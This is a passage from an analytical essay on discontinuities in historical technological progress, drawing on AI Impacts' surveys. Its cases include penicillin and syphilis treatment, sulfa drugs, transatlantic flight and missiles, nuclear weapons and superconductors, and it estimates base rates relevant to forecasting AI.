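|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenic and bismuth | 25% | 90% | about 23% |
| Penicillin, results before May 1944 | about 100% | 85% | about 85% |
| Penicillin, results after May 1944 | about 100% | 60% | about 60% |

On these numbers, penicillin cured 3.8 times as many of the people who started treatment, or 2.7 times as many on the worse results. Comparing cure rates alone misses this difference. Grace estimated that penicillin was worth at least thirty years of progress, and perhaps much more, if it really treated four times as many patients, both drugs cured most of those who finished treatment, many patients would otherwise have died, and little had changed since salvarsan.

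Nobody has the data to check this, but the formula for exponential trends gives the size of the jump for any assumed cure rate in 1910. Suppose doctors cured 22.5 per cent of patients who started treatment in 1943 and 85 per cent in 1945. If salvarsan cured about 6 per cent in 1910, the jump is roughly thirty years. If it cured 15 per cent, the jump is more than 100 years. The jump falls below ten years only if salvarsan cured under about 0.6 per cent, or under 1.5 per cent if penicillin cured only 60 per cent. Wechselmann's enthusiasm in 1910 would be surprising if the cure rate was that low.

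The inputs may be wrong, though. Grace was puzzled that so many people would abandon treatment for such a deadly disease, and took this as a sign that she had made a mistake. The one-quarter completion figure comes from a single paper. If half of patients had finished, arsenic would have cured 45 per cent of all patients, and penicillin's advantage would shrink to a factor of about 1.9. The rapid arsenic courses of the early 1940s may also have raised completion before penicillin arrived, leaving penicillin less to improve on.

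The table also combines a cure rate from before May 1944 with a completion rate from a later form of the drug. Early penicillin treatment took around sixty injections over seven and a half days, so patients had to stay in hospital. Willcox credited the high completion rate to a slow-release version in oil and beeswax, introduced in 1945, which let doctors treat outpatients. Two years is short compared with a thirty-year jump, but the improvement came in at least two steps.

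The remaining metric is the burden of treatment on the patient. AI Impacts compares about eight days of penicillin with a year of arsenic and bismuth, while Grace had earlier compared eight days with more than twenty days. Penicillin saved no time over the rapid arsenic courses, which could take as little as five days. Its advantage over them was safety, for which neither Grace nor AI Impacts found figures. Judging qualitatively, Grace guessed that penicillin might have been worth a few decades of earlier progress in reducing costs, including suffering, but probably not much more. AI Impacts tentatively guessed in 2020 that it was not a large discontinuity in cost.

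These two guesses are compatible, because a few decades would be only a moderate discontinuity. The finding that penicillin "did not jump" therefore applies to cases and deaths. On the burden of treatment, even Grace's guess would put penicillin over the ten-year threshold, though she would not have called such a jump robust without a measured trend to support it.

AI Impacts doubted that the jump was large because salvarsan had also been an enormous advance, only about thirty years earlier. But syphilis treatment could equally have jumped twice. If mercury cured almost nobody, salvarsan may have been a discontinuity too. Averaging it into the earlier trend makes the trend look steep and penicillin look ordinary. One jump can hide the next in this way in any series that AI Impacts measures from its first point. The death records can't show whether salvarsan was a discontinuity, because they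 begin in 1916, after it was already in use.

### Sulfa drugs and the wider fall in infectious disease

Penicillin also cures infections that had less effective earlier treatments than syphilis did. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* reports that in 1941, just before penicillin, bloodstream infections with the common bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* killed 80 per cent of patients. AI Impacts might well have found a jump if it had tracked survival from blood infections instead of deaths from syphilis, though it would have needed a series of earlier survival rates to measure one.

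Armstrong, Conn and Pinner (1999), in *Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality in the United States*, found that annual deaths from infectious diseases fell from 797 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 36 in 1980. The decline was fastest between 1938 and 1952, at 8.2 per cent a year. Based on these figures, it averaged about 2.8 per cent a year over the other sixty-six years.

The fast period cut the death rate by about 70 per cent in fourteen years. At the slower pace, the same fall would have taken about forty-two years, so by 1952 the country was roughly twenty-eight years ahead. It gained only about two years of that lead each year, so no single year comes close to a ten-year jump. The episode looks like a change in the rate of progress that lasted fourteen years and then ended. A researcher who compared only 1938 with 1952 would see a moderate discontinuity.

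The rapid fall started several years too early for penicillin to have caused it. It coincided with doctors beginning to use sulfa drugs widely in the second half of the 1930s. These are synthetic chemicals that stop bacteria from multiplying. Pneumonia shows their effect most clearly. According to Gordon, in *Mortality in the United States, 1900-1950*, the death rate from influenza and pneumonia swung widely between 1900 and 1937 but never dropped below 95.7 per 100,000. The median for 1932 to 1937 was 104.2. The rate was 80.4 in 1938 and 31.3 by 1950.

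In 1938 the rate was 23 per cent below the recent median, a striking drop for one year, and 16 per cent below the previous record low. It is hard to say whether this was a discontinuity, because the rate had fluctuated for decades and there was no steady trend to compare it with. Flu seasons also vary a great deal, and a mild winter may explain some of the fall. The continued decline to 1950 is better evidence of a lasting change.

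To separate the effect of sulfa drugs from that of other improvements, Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith (2010), in *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality*, used time-series methods and difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a treatment with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. They estimated that between 1937 and 1943 sulfa drugs cut maternal deaths by 24 to 36 per cent, pneumonia deaths by 17 to 32 per cent, and scarlet fever deaths by 52 to 65 per cent.

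Those are big effects for six years. Maternal deaths may be the best candidate for a jump, because Gordon says the rate stayed high until the 1930s, then began a slow decline that sped up sharply after 1936. When the earlier trend is nearly flat, even a modest fall equals many years of progress at the earlier rate. Along with the drugs, Gordon credits medical committees that studied maternal deaths and better control of bleeding for part of the improvement.

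Sulfa drugs brought a large jump in progress against scarlet fever but barely changed the national death rate. *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* estimates that they reduced overall mortality by 2 to 3 per cent and raised life expectancy by 0.4 to 0.7 years. The total American death rate fell by 44 per cent between 1900 and 1950, or about 1.2 per cent a year, so the reduction from sulfa drugs equalled about two years of progress at that rate.

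One reason is that infections were already killing far fewer people. Death rates from diarrhoea and related diseases fell by 96 per cent between 1900 and 1950, which Gordon attributed mainly to better sanitation. Typhoid deaths fell from 31.3 per 100,000 to 0.1 after towns protected their water and milk and improved sewage disposal. Cancer and diseases of the heart, blood vessels and kidneys rose from 24 per cent of recorded deaths to 68 per cent, and antibiotics could do little about most of these. In 1953 Gordon called the new drugs a major event in the history of medicine, but conceded that their immediate effect on the total death rate had not been very great.

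Tuberculosis declined in a similar way. Gordon calculated that its death rate fell by as large a percentage between 1945 and 1950 as in the previous fifteen years. By 1950 the decline was about ten years ahead of its old pace, but this lead also built up over several years. Penicillin does not work against tuberculosis, but streptomycin, an antibiotic that does, came into use in the same period, though Gordon also pointed to hospital care and rising living standards.

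### An abrupt invention and its gradual spread

Treatment for individual patients changed quickly. In May 1943 doctors could treat syphilis only with arsenic and bismuth, and a month later four seamen on Staten Island were getting penicillin. National statistics changed much more slowly because they also depend on how many people get the treatment, which requires factories, clinics, money and patients who come in.

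At first, short supply limited the use of penicillin. In the autumn of 1943 the organisers of the syphilis trial expected to have enough for 350 patients a month. The drug was so scarce that until the mid-1940s doctors recovered it from patients' urine and reused it, according to *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*. By the spring of 1944 American firms had made 2.3 million doses for the invasion of Normandy. AI Impacts, citing Wikipedia, gives production as 646 billion units a year by June 1945, though this is probably a monthly total. Even if it is a yearly total, it would be enough for about 540,000 courses of the size Mahoney gave his first patients. Three years earlier there had been enough for ten people.

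That enormous growth came from many separate improvements. Researchers at a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, replaced one sugar with another, then found that adding corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn milling, raised the yield tenfold. They looked for strains of mould that would grow throughout a tank instead of only on the surface, and the most productive came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a Peoria market. Other laboratories used X-rays and then ultraviolet light to make that strain even more productive. The War Production Board chose 21 firms out of more than 175 and gave them priority for building materials. In March 1944, nearly sixteen years after Fleming's discovery, Pfizer opened the first large commercial plant to grow the mould in tanks.

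Organisations also differed in how fast they could switch. The Army could order its doctors to use penicillin, and did so while the scientists running the trial were still withholding their final verdict. Civilian medicine took longer. *A WHO study of treatment schedules for early syphilis* (Willcox, 1954) surveyed leading specialists and clinics in 55 countries ten years after penicillin's introduction. About 65 per cent used it alone, while another 29 per cent did not yet trust it by itself and combined it with other drugs. Ordinary clinics probably changed later than these leading ones.

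A drug can also spread unevenly within one country. Jayachandran and colleagues found that sulfa drugs benefited white Americans more than black Americans. A national average combines groups that get a new treatment early with groups that get it late, so a change that may have been sudden for each group looks more gradual.

The right metric therefore depends on what a forecaster wants to know. The share of patients doctors could cure with the best available treatment would be the best measure of how much warning they had, and it may have jumped by decades' worth of progress between 1943 and 1945. Cases and deaths are more useful for judging how soon the public benefited, and those improved over many years.

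The gains from spreading an invention can also reverse while the invention works as well as ever. American syphilis rates reached a record low in the late 1950s and began climbing again in the early 1960s. Parascandola suggests that changing sexual behaviour and reduced funding for public venereal disease programmes may have contributed. In 2022 states reported more than 207,000 cases, the most since the 1950s, according to CDC's *2022 U.S. Syphilis Cases Reach Highest Numbers Since the 1950s* (2024), although the disease is still curable.

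## How common were jumps among the technologies studied?

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 21 areas, including penicillin. Some areas had several metrics, so the survey covers 38 trends. Twenty of these contain at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Those 20 trends have 88 discontinuities in total, 39 of them large (at least 100 years). But many of the 88 come from trends with such patchy data that a surprising point is weak evidence of a jump. Grace judged only 20 of the 88 robust, and 14 of those are large.

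Ten events caused those 14 jumps, because one event can move several metrics. The Pyramid of Djoser appears in three lists of tall structures, the Great Eastern in both measures of ship size, and the first non-stop transatlantic flight in the speed records for passengers and for military payloads. The table lists the ten events, which also come first in AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014). The last column gives the size of each jump, recalculated from the same records using the exponential formula.

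| Event | Year | Metric | Published size (years) | Size on an exponential trend (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | about 9,000 | same |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | 416 (tonnage), 407 (displacement) | same |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | about 200 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | about 12 |
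| Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 | about 60 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 | about 100 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest span between two supports | 132 | about 54 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 | same |
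| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | about 500 | about 28 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 | about 33 |

AI Impacts treated the trends behind Djoser, the Great Eastern and nuclear weapons as exponential, and the other seven as linear. If all ten trends are treated as exponential, five of the discontinuities fall below 100 years and become moderate, and the transatlantic flight only just stays large. This changes the count by more than the three events that Grace thought further checking might add or remove.

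Exponential trends do not always give better figures. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858 and carried a short message about 32 times faster than the best ship. An exponential curve fitted to the ships and that one cable predicts further leaps of the same kind, so the second cable looks ordinary. For bridges, neither a straight line nor an exponential curve fits. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* found that the sizes of the jumps, and even which bridges count as jumps, depend on the trend chosen. The George Washington Bridge was one of five bridges that counted as jumps under every linear trend AI Impacts tried.

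Another five events caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years: the warship HMS Warrior (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 jet (1956), pellets that the United States shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in Dubai (2009). The remaining 48 events appear to be jumps, but their trends are too unclear to be sure. Tall structures, big ships and Atlantic crossings account for 62 of the 88 discontinuities.

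### Famous inventions without a robust jump

Several inventions with a reputation for changing everything produced no robust jump on the metrics AI Impacts checked.

- **Printing.** European book production ran more than a century ahead of its trend after the printing press, which was not unusual for so sparse a series. The clearer change was in growth, as the time it took output to double fell from 104 years to 43. Book prices also dropped sharply, though not long after a similar drop that paper may have caused by replacing parchment.
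- **Whitney's cotton gin.** It put the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day some 10 to 25 years ahead, on poor data. American cotton production was already growing just as fast before it, and people went on using other methods for at least sixty years.
- **Optical fibre.** The usual measure of a communication line, its capacity multiplied by the distance it covers, rose smoothly from 1840 to 2015, through the change from copper to fibre. So did total cable capacity under the Atlantic.
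- **Particle accelerators.** Three separate measures of how hard these machines can drive particles all rose without a ten-year jump.

Chess programs and image recognition, the two AI trends in the survey, had no jump of ten years either.

A different metric might have changed some of these results. Nuclear weapons multiplied the energy in each kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they made explosive power cheaper. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace calculated that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The telegraph might not have counted as a jump if the metric had been the time taken to deliver a long letter.

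### Four frequencies from one survey

How common jumps were depends on what one counts, so the table gives four answers for jumps that are both large and robust. The last column covers only the trends that had such a jump at some point.

| What is counted | All trends | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Trends with a large robust jump | 32% | – |
| Chance of one per year of a trend | 0.1% | 0.2% |
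| Share of new data points that were one | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Share of total progress that came from them | 14% | 38% |

The 32 per cent is 12 of the 38 trends. (With the exponential sizes it would be 9 of 38, or 24 per cent.) It is the chance of finding a jump somewhere in the period for which data exist, which ranges from a few years for image recognition to about twelve thousand for tall structures, not the chance of a jump in any particular decade.

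AI Impacts calculated the yearly figure by averaging the rates for individual trends, so a short trend counts as much as a long one. Pooling every year of every metric instead gives a discontinuity rate of about 0.02 per cent a year, but thousands of years with hardly any data dominate that number, and most of the jumps happened after 1800. Jumps don't seem to have become more frequent since then. Of the nine events since 1900 that caused large or moderate robust jumps, seven had happened by 1960.

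To turn a yearly rate into a forecast, take the chance of no jump in one year, multiply it by itself for each year, and subtract the result from one. For ten years of a single trend:

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01, or about 1 per cent

Now take a field that sets a new record every month, and use the rate per data point. For one year:

1 − 0.986¹² ≈ 0.16, or about 16 per cent

The survey implies either a 1 per cent or an 82 per cent chance of at least one large robust jump over the same ten years, with the higher figure applying to the monthly field.

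The two rates roughly agree for the technologies in the survey, since 1.4 per cent per record and 0.1 per cent per year together imply a new record about every fourteen years. They give different estimates for a field such as AI, where new records arrive far more often, and neither can simply be applied there. The yearly rate averages over long periods when few people were trying to build a taller tower or a longer bridge, whereas thousands of researchers in one field may make as many attempts in a year as those builders made in a century.

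The rate per record has the opposite fault. When records come every fourteen years, a typical step is worth fourteen years of progress, so a 100-year jump is about seven typical steps. When they come monthly, a 100-year jump is 1,200 typical steps. We have no reason to think that a jump of 1,200 typical steps is as likely as a jump of seven. Testing twice as often could also double a field's apparent risk without any change in the technology.

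The share of progress avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on counting years or records. Grace takes it as the chance that a given level of progress arrives in a large robust jump, which is close to what people want to know when they ask whether AI will jump past human level. The starting estimate is then 14 per cent, or 16 per cent if progress is measured in logarithms. The estimate still depends on where each series stops. The explosives series ends with the early nuclear bombs, so one jump accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of its progress. If the series had stopped in 1944, that share would have been zero.

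Lasting changes in the growth rate were at least as common as large robust jumps. Grace found a fairly sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. She had not measured this carefully, but if the pattern holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress may follow.

### The selection problem

All of these frequencies come from trends that somebody thought might have jumped. To see how much that matters, suppose history contains 1,000 trends with usable data. If the search found every trend with a large robust jump, because people remember such jumps well, the true share is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2 per cent. If it found only one in ten of them, the true share is 12 per cent. We can't tell from the survey which is closer.

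Grace came to think that jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that there were few. But later suggestions were better, and her group also found many discontinuities where it had not particularly been looking, which is some evidence that there are more than the 12 it identified.

Other weaknesses lower the count. AI Impacts left out many suggestions because it could find no data on them, and it followed some trends for only a short time, such as an optical-fibre series covering 1975 to 2000. At a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a 25-year trend has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a large robust jump, so a smooth record there is weak evidence of how common jumps are.

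Missing early data can also make jumps appear that never happened. Two obscure cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each look like a leap of over a thousand years, probably because nobody recorded the machines that came between them. The Pyramid of Djoser has a milder version of this problem. The trend before it rests on a rise from 5 metres to 13 over about six thousand years, and the 13-metre record belongs to the Anu Ziggurat, a platform in ancient Mesopotamia. Grace noticed that the platform supported a temple that looked about as tall as the platform itself. Counting both gives a height of about 26 metres, and the exponential formula then puts Djoser about 1,800 years ahead of the trend instead of 8,500 (the published 9,000 is rounded). That is still a large jump, but nearly four-fifths smaller.

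Whether a discontinuity counted as robust was one researcher's judgement, and that judgement removed 25 of the 39 large discontinuities. The Eiffel Tower is an example. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights*, the tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure standing at the time. The first number is so large because the all-time record had hardly moved since the pyramids. The second trend shows more recent growth because it includes church spires that became the tallest structures after taller ones fell down. Grace counted the 54-year jump as robust and the 10,000-year one as not. That is a sensible reading of such a flat all-time record, but accepting its trend at face value would add the Meidum pyramid, the Washington Monument and the Eiffel Tower to the table above.

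The published counts differ slightly, and AI Impacts kept adding cases after the 2020 count, but neither changes the broad result. Grace's post gives 37 trends at the start and 38 later on, and it mentions eight jumps in the displacement of Royal Navy ships where the AI Impacts case study lists six. Among the later cases, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) found that Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight was a 23-year jump in the record for human altitude.

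### Sempere's fifty technologies

A base rate should be estimated from technologies that were not chosen for their jumps. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere warned that the Great Eastern had come to his attention because it was surprising, so it was weak evidence of how common such cases are. He also studied the time it takes to travel round the world, and there the choice of curve mattered as much as it does for the ten events. The liners and trains of 1870 were 740 years ahead on a linear trend and 1,986 on a logarithmic one, while Gagarin was one year ahead on the linear trend and 27.5 on the logarithmic one.

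His later study, *a prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), starts from Wikipedia's list of articles on the history of technology, whose editors presumably did not choose entries with jumps in mind. Sempere took fifty entries, read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 per cent of the fifty technologies. The big jumps include aviation, printing, radar, aluminium production and nuclear weapons. Telephones, ceramics and roller coasters were among the 18 that probably had no jump.

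This method is faster and looser than measuring years of progress, but it also covers technologies for which no numbers exist, which Sempere saw as an advantage. In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) attributed the jump in aviation to the Wright brothers, whom he considered more analytical and capable than anyone before them. Some of the other entries are easier to dispute. It isn't clear which metric jumped for petroleum. Sempere granted that the MOSFET, the transistor type that made later miniaturisation possible, was worse than its predecessor in its first years, which sounds more like a gradual takeover. He suspected that his own interest in jumps made him see too many.

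To compare his result with the AI Impacts survey, Sempere assumed that closer study would confirm a third of the big jumps as large and robust. That leaves 4 out of 50, or 8 per cent, a quarter of the survey's 32 per cent. A gap of about this size would be expected if the survey's trends were chosen because they seemed to contain jumps. But the one-third is a guess, and Sempere thought requiring robustness excludes real jumps with poor records, such as the fall in book prices after printing.

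A researcher from AI Impacts tested the guess in the comments. The group had already investigated eight of the fifty technologies, seven of which Sempere had marked as plausibly big. It had found large, robust jumps in three of those seven, or 43 per cent. As Sempere replied, eight cases are too few to settle much. If the true rate were 32 per cent, finding jumps in two of the eight would be about as likely as finding them in three.

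The same researcher worried that a broad entry such as robotics contains many narrower technologies, so it could easily include a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Sempere split his list to check. Big jumps made up 24 per cent of both the broad and the narrower entries, though medium-sized jumps were more common among the broad ones, at 29 per cent against 10. Another commenter doubted the whole exercise, arguing that anybody who digs through enough archives can make an abrupt change look smooth. He preferred to ask whether a change came too fast for other groups to react, as large Western ships might have for Tokugawa Japan. Sempere answered that he had not dug through archives in that way. For example, he counted radar as a jump even though it improved through several versions during the Second World War.

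Sempere based his rate of about 1 per cent a year only on technologies that had big jumps. Leaving out printing, those jumps came after 88 years on average, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. A rate for all the technologies must also include the years in which the others didn't jump. There were 38 others, each with at most 270 years between 1750 and 2020, and 11 jumps spread over all that time come to at least 0.1 per cent a year. Sempere also got about 0.1 per cent, by multiplying his 1 per cent by the roughly 10 per cent of technologies that he expected to have a large robust jump.

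The match with the AI Impacts figure is partly coincidence. Sempere judged the 11 jumps "big" by eye, and most are not robust, while the survey's rate covers only large robust jumps in trends chosen because they seemed likely to contain them. For AI, he raised the estimate to a 30 per cent chance of a large robust jump at some point, or perhaps 2 per cent a year. He based this on his forecasting experience and a suspicion that the language model GPT-3 had been a jump, and he expected the number to change substantially if he thought about it more.

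## What made some technologies jump?

A base rate treats every technology alike. If forecasters knew why some technologies jumped, they could ask which of them AI resembles and might even predict a jump. Grace looked for the causes of the ten events with large, robust jumps. Most of her explanations are informed guesses, because old records document the size of a jump much better than its cause. A few rest on arithmetic that anyone can check, and the clearest of these is about flight.

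### Aircraft, missiles and the width of the Atlantic

Until the end of the First World War, the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Passenger liners competing for the Blue Riband, an unofficial speed title for liners in regular service, raised the record from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 in 1909. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in around 16 hours, averaging 106 knots. At the liners' rate of about 0.22 knots a year, gaining another 80 knots would have taken 361 years. It took ten, so AI Impacts reports a jump of 351 years.

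Aircraft did not suddenly get faster in 1919. The airspeed record rose without a single ten-year jump until 1956, as AI Impacts found. But a plane can't set an Atlantic record until it can fly about 1,600 miles in one hop, and the first planes in 1903 flew only hundreds of feet. For sixteen years designers made planes faster without affecting the Atlantic record at all. When range reached 1,600 miles, all those gains entered the record on one day. (Another crew had crossed in several hops a few weeks earlier, but took more than ten days.)

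The size of the jump depended on how many years planes lacked the range to cross the ocean. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, a speed the liners didn't average until 1909. Grace calculated that if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Over the next half-century, the airspeed record rose by an average of 14 knots a year. Since the liners gained only about 0.22 knots a year, each year of waiting added about sixty years (14 ÷ 0.22) to the eventual jump.

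A forecaster in 1910 could have predicted this jump by following planes as well as ships. Planes were already about as fast as liners and were improving much faster, so the only open question was when their range would reach 1,600 miles. The forecaster could have estimated a rough date for the jump by extrapolating range, and its size by extrapolating airspeed to that date. But it is easier to pick the right rival technology in hindsight. In 1910 there were other inventions to watch too, and no guarantee that planes would keep improving.

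Range and speed are separate qualities in a plane, but not in a ballistic missile, which gets a short push and then coasts like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, travels a distance of

range = v² ÷ g

where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To cover 1,600 miles (2,575 kilometres), v must be about 5,000 metres per second. The horizontal part of that speed is about 3,550 metres per second, or 6,900 knots, close to the 7,000 that Grace gives. The fastest plane to have crossed the Atlantic by 1945 averaged 288 knots.

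The Soviet Union's R-7, the first intercontinental missile, flew successfully in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts its speed at around 10,000 knots, a jump equal to around 500 years of progress at the previous rate. Grace estimated that it cut the time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. The missile's true speed is uncertain, but any plausible speed gives a jump of more than 100 years. A smaller jump on the linear trend would require a speed below 2,314 knots, and at that speed the missile would have come down within 300 kilometres of its launch site.

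Evidence for this jump in the speed of transatlantic weapons was available more than a decade ahead. In 1944 a German V-2 rocket climbed to 174,600 metres, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020), which takes a launch speed of at least 1,850 metres per second. Fired at 45 degrees, the same rocket would have moved horizontally at about 2,500 knots, nearly nine times as fast as the fastest transatlantic plane, but only for about 350 kilometres. To cross the ocean, rockets had to be 2.7 times faster. Once engineers achieved that, the speed of weapons crossing the ocean would jump from hundreds of knots to thousands, unless planes had caught up first.

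Jet cars raised the land speed record without a sudden jump because the record has no minimum speed for entry. Jet engines could in principle push cars far beyond the speeds of piston engines, but slow jet cars could still compete. The first jet cars to beat the old record beat it only slightly, and jet cars then improved at a much faster rate. A record therefore starts rising faster, without jumping, when a faster-improving technology can compete from the start, but it jumps when an entry requirement keeps that technology out for years.

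### Nuclear weapons and warm superconductors

Engineers measure explosives by relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. Gunpowder scores about 0.5, and by 1942 the best chemical explosive scored 1.85. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, scored about 4,500. On an exponential trend starting with gunpowder, effectiveness had grown by about 0.11 per cent a year, so the jump to Fat Man should have taken about 6,800 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also tests a linear trend and an exponential trend without gunpowder, and both give more than 3,000 years. These figures slightly understate the jump, because Fat Man's weight includes the whole bomb and the older explosives' weights don't.

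Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, explained the jump by the difference in energy density between chemical and nuclear materials. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release it from the nucleus. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and hydrogen, the most energy-dense chemical fuel Grace listed, stores 142. Tritium, the least energy-dense nuclear source listed, stores 583,529, and uranium stores about 80 million. No listed material falls between hydrogen and tritium, so a series of slightly better materials could not have led from chemical explosives to nuclear weapons.

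That doesn't quite explain the jump, because the first nuclear bomb could have been a very bad one, just as early jet engines used little of what jets could do. Grace's explanation was that a nuclear explosion needs a critical mass, enough material packed closely enough for the chain reaction to sustain itself. A bomb with less than that does almost nothing. She concluded that if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and put in a little effort each year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then, suddenly, powerful ones.

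Weak nuclear weapons are possible, as a reader pointed out in the comments. A bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium can "fizzle", blowing itself apart before most of the material reacts, and the United States later built a bomb with the power of only about 10 tons of TNT. But this makes little difference to the size of the jump. If Fat Man had fizzled at a twentieth of its power, its relative effectiveness would have been 225, still about 4,200 years ahead of the trend. To be less than a century ahead, it would have needed a relative effectiveness of about 2.1, barely better than the chemical explosives of the time.

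Fat Man used nuclear energy inefficiently. By 1960, some nuclear devices had 1,000 times more energy per kilogram, according to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022).

Superconductors, which lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, also jumped after a discovery in basic physics, but in two steps. Mercury, the first one found, superconducts only below about 4 kelvin (4 degrees above absolute zero). Researchers had raised the record temperature to 23 kelvin by 1973, and the accepted theory, published in 1957, seemed to rule out anything above about 30. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who had abandoned the usual metal alloys for ceramics containing copper and oxygen, found one that worked at 35 kelvin. A related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, reached 93 kelvin the next year.

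Physicists had most reason to be surprised by the 1986 material, which broke the supposed limit and won its discoverers a Nobel Prize. But it was only 26 years ahead of the trend, and Grace didn't count the jump as robust because the record was so uneven. The 1987 material was 140 years ahead, though it posed no new challenge to the theory. So the discovery first produced a fairly ordinary record, and the large jump came when researchers started searching similar ceramics. Grace wondered why they found the least remarkable of these first. She suspected that many were unremarkable, and that people remember only the ones found before the better ones.

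A new theory can also remove a limit that engineers had set for themselves. Long suspension bridges usually had stiff trusses along their sides and a span about 60 times the thickness of the deck. Othmar Ammann, who designed the George Washington Bridge, left out the trusses because of an unconfirmed theory that the weight of a long deck would steady it. The bridge's span was about 350 times the thickness of its deck and nearly twice the previous record.

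New science is a weak predictor of jumps, though. Grace skimmed a list of twentieth-century advances in basic science and counted about 70 comparable to these two, including penicillin. Many improved understanding of subjects such as distant stars without adding any new capability. The eight trends in her survey most closely tied to basic physics were not unusually prone to jumps. The laser also relied on new physics, but Korzekwa points out that the first one made a spot too faint to photograph for publication. A laser needs no critical mass, so its builder could start with a weak version.

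### Determined backers and large budgets

The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Grace put its cost at roughly 1 per cent of America's GDP in 1943, spread over a few years. This spending seems to have mostly affected the timing of the jump rather than caused it. Chemical explosives were improving so slowly that if the United States had spent far less and finished in 1960, the bomb would still have been nearly 6,800 years ahead of the trend.

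The physics may instead have caused some of the spending. Nobody had reason to buy a small, cheap nuclear weapon first, so the choice was between a huge project and none. Physicists began to think a bomb was plausible in about 1939, just as a world war made governments willing to pay heavily for speed. Building several kinds of uranium plant at once accounted for about half the cost. Grace thought the war and the discovery probably coincided by chance.

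Korzekwa gives the project's circumstances a bigger role. He thinks most new technologies start out nearly useless, and nuclear weapons are the clearest exception he knows. The scientists worked in secret, in a hurry, and with extremely scarce materials, so they solved many practical problems before testing anything. He thinks that without that pressure they would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon. A clumsy device might still have been a large jump in explosive power for its weight, but armies would have noticed it less.

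The transatlantic telegraph depended on one businessman, Cyrus West Field, who led all five attempts to lay a cable between 1857 and 1866, put in much of his own money, and formed new companies when the old ones failed. The 1858 cable worked but broke down within weeks, and Korzekwa traces the failure to disagreements among its makers about how signals travel through very long wires. The public lost confidence, and Field took until 1864 to raise more capital. In 1865 a new cable snapped after 1,062 miles had been laid. The 1866 cable lasted, and it carried a short message about 78 times faster than the 1858 cable.

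Field may have brought the transatlantic telegraph forward by years, but he had little influence on the size of the jump. Telegraphs already worked on land, and a cable could carry no messages across the ocean until it was complete. Whenever somebody finished one, messages would go from the speed of a steamship to the speed of the telegraph. The transatlantic telegraph therefore resembles the transatlantic flight more than a breakthrough in speed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* notes that the metric excludes technologies that only worked over land, such as chains of signalling towers, which AI Impacts had expected to make a jump more likely.

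The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump came from the ambition of Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the most celebrated British engineer of his time, who wanted a ship that could carry 4,000 passengers to Australia without refuelling. The ship was about 400 years ahead of the trend in warship size, or only 11 to 13 years ahead if that trend is extrapolated as a curve that reaches infinity in the 1860s. Its double iron hull made the size possible, since wooden ships were reaching their limits and the longest wooden warships of the period strained at the seams. But the navy's first iron-hulled warship, HMS *Warrior*, was only 59 to 77 years ahead of the trend two years later, so iron probably explains a minor part of the *Great Eastern*'s lead.

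There was little demand for a ship as large as the Great Eastern. There was never enough traffic to Australia for it, and on the Atlantic it couldn't compete with faster ships. Its first American venture brought in $120,000, when the company had hoped for $700,000. After it hit a rock, no American dry dock was large enough to hold it for repairs. The owners sold it in 1864, and it then laid the telegraph cable of 1866. AI Impacts attributes its exceptional size to some combination of innovation and poor financial decisions.

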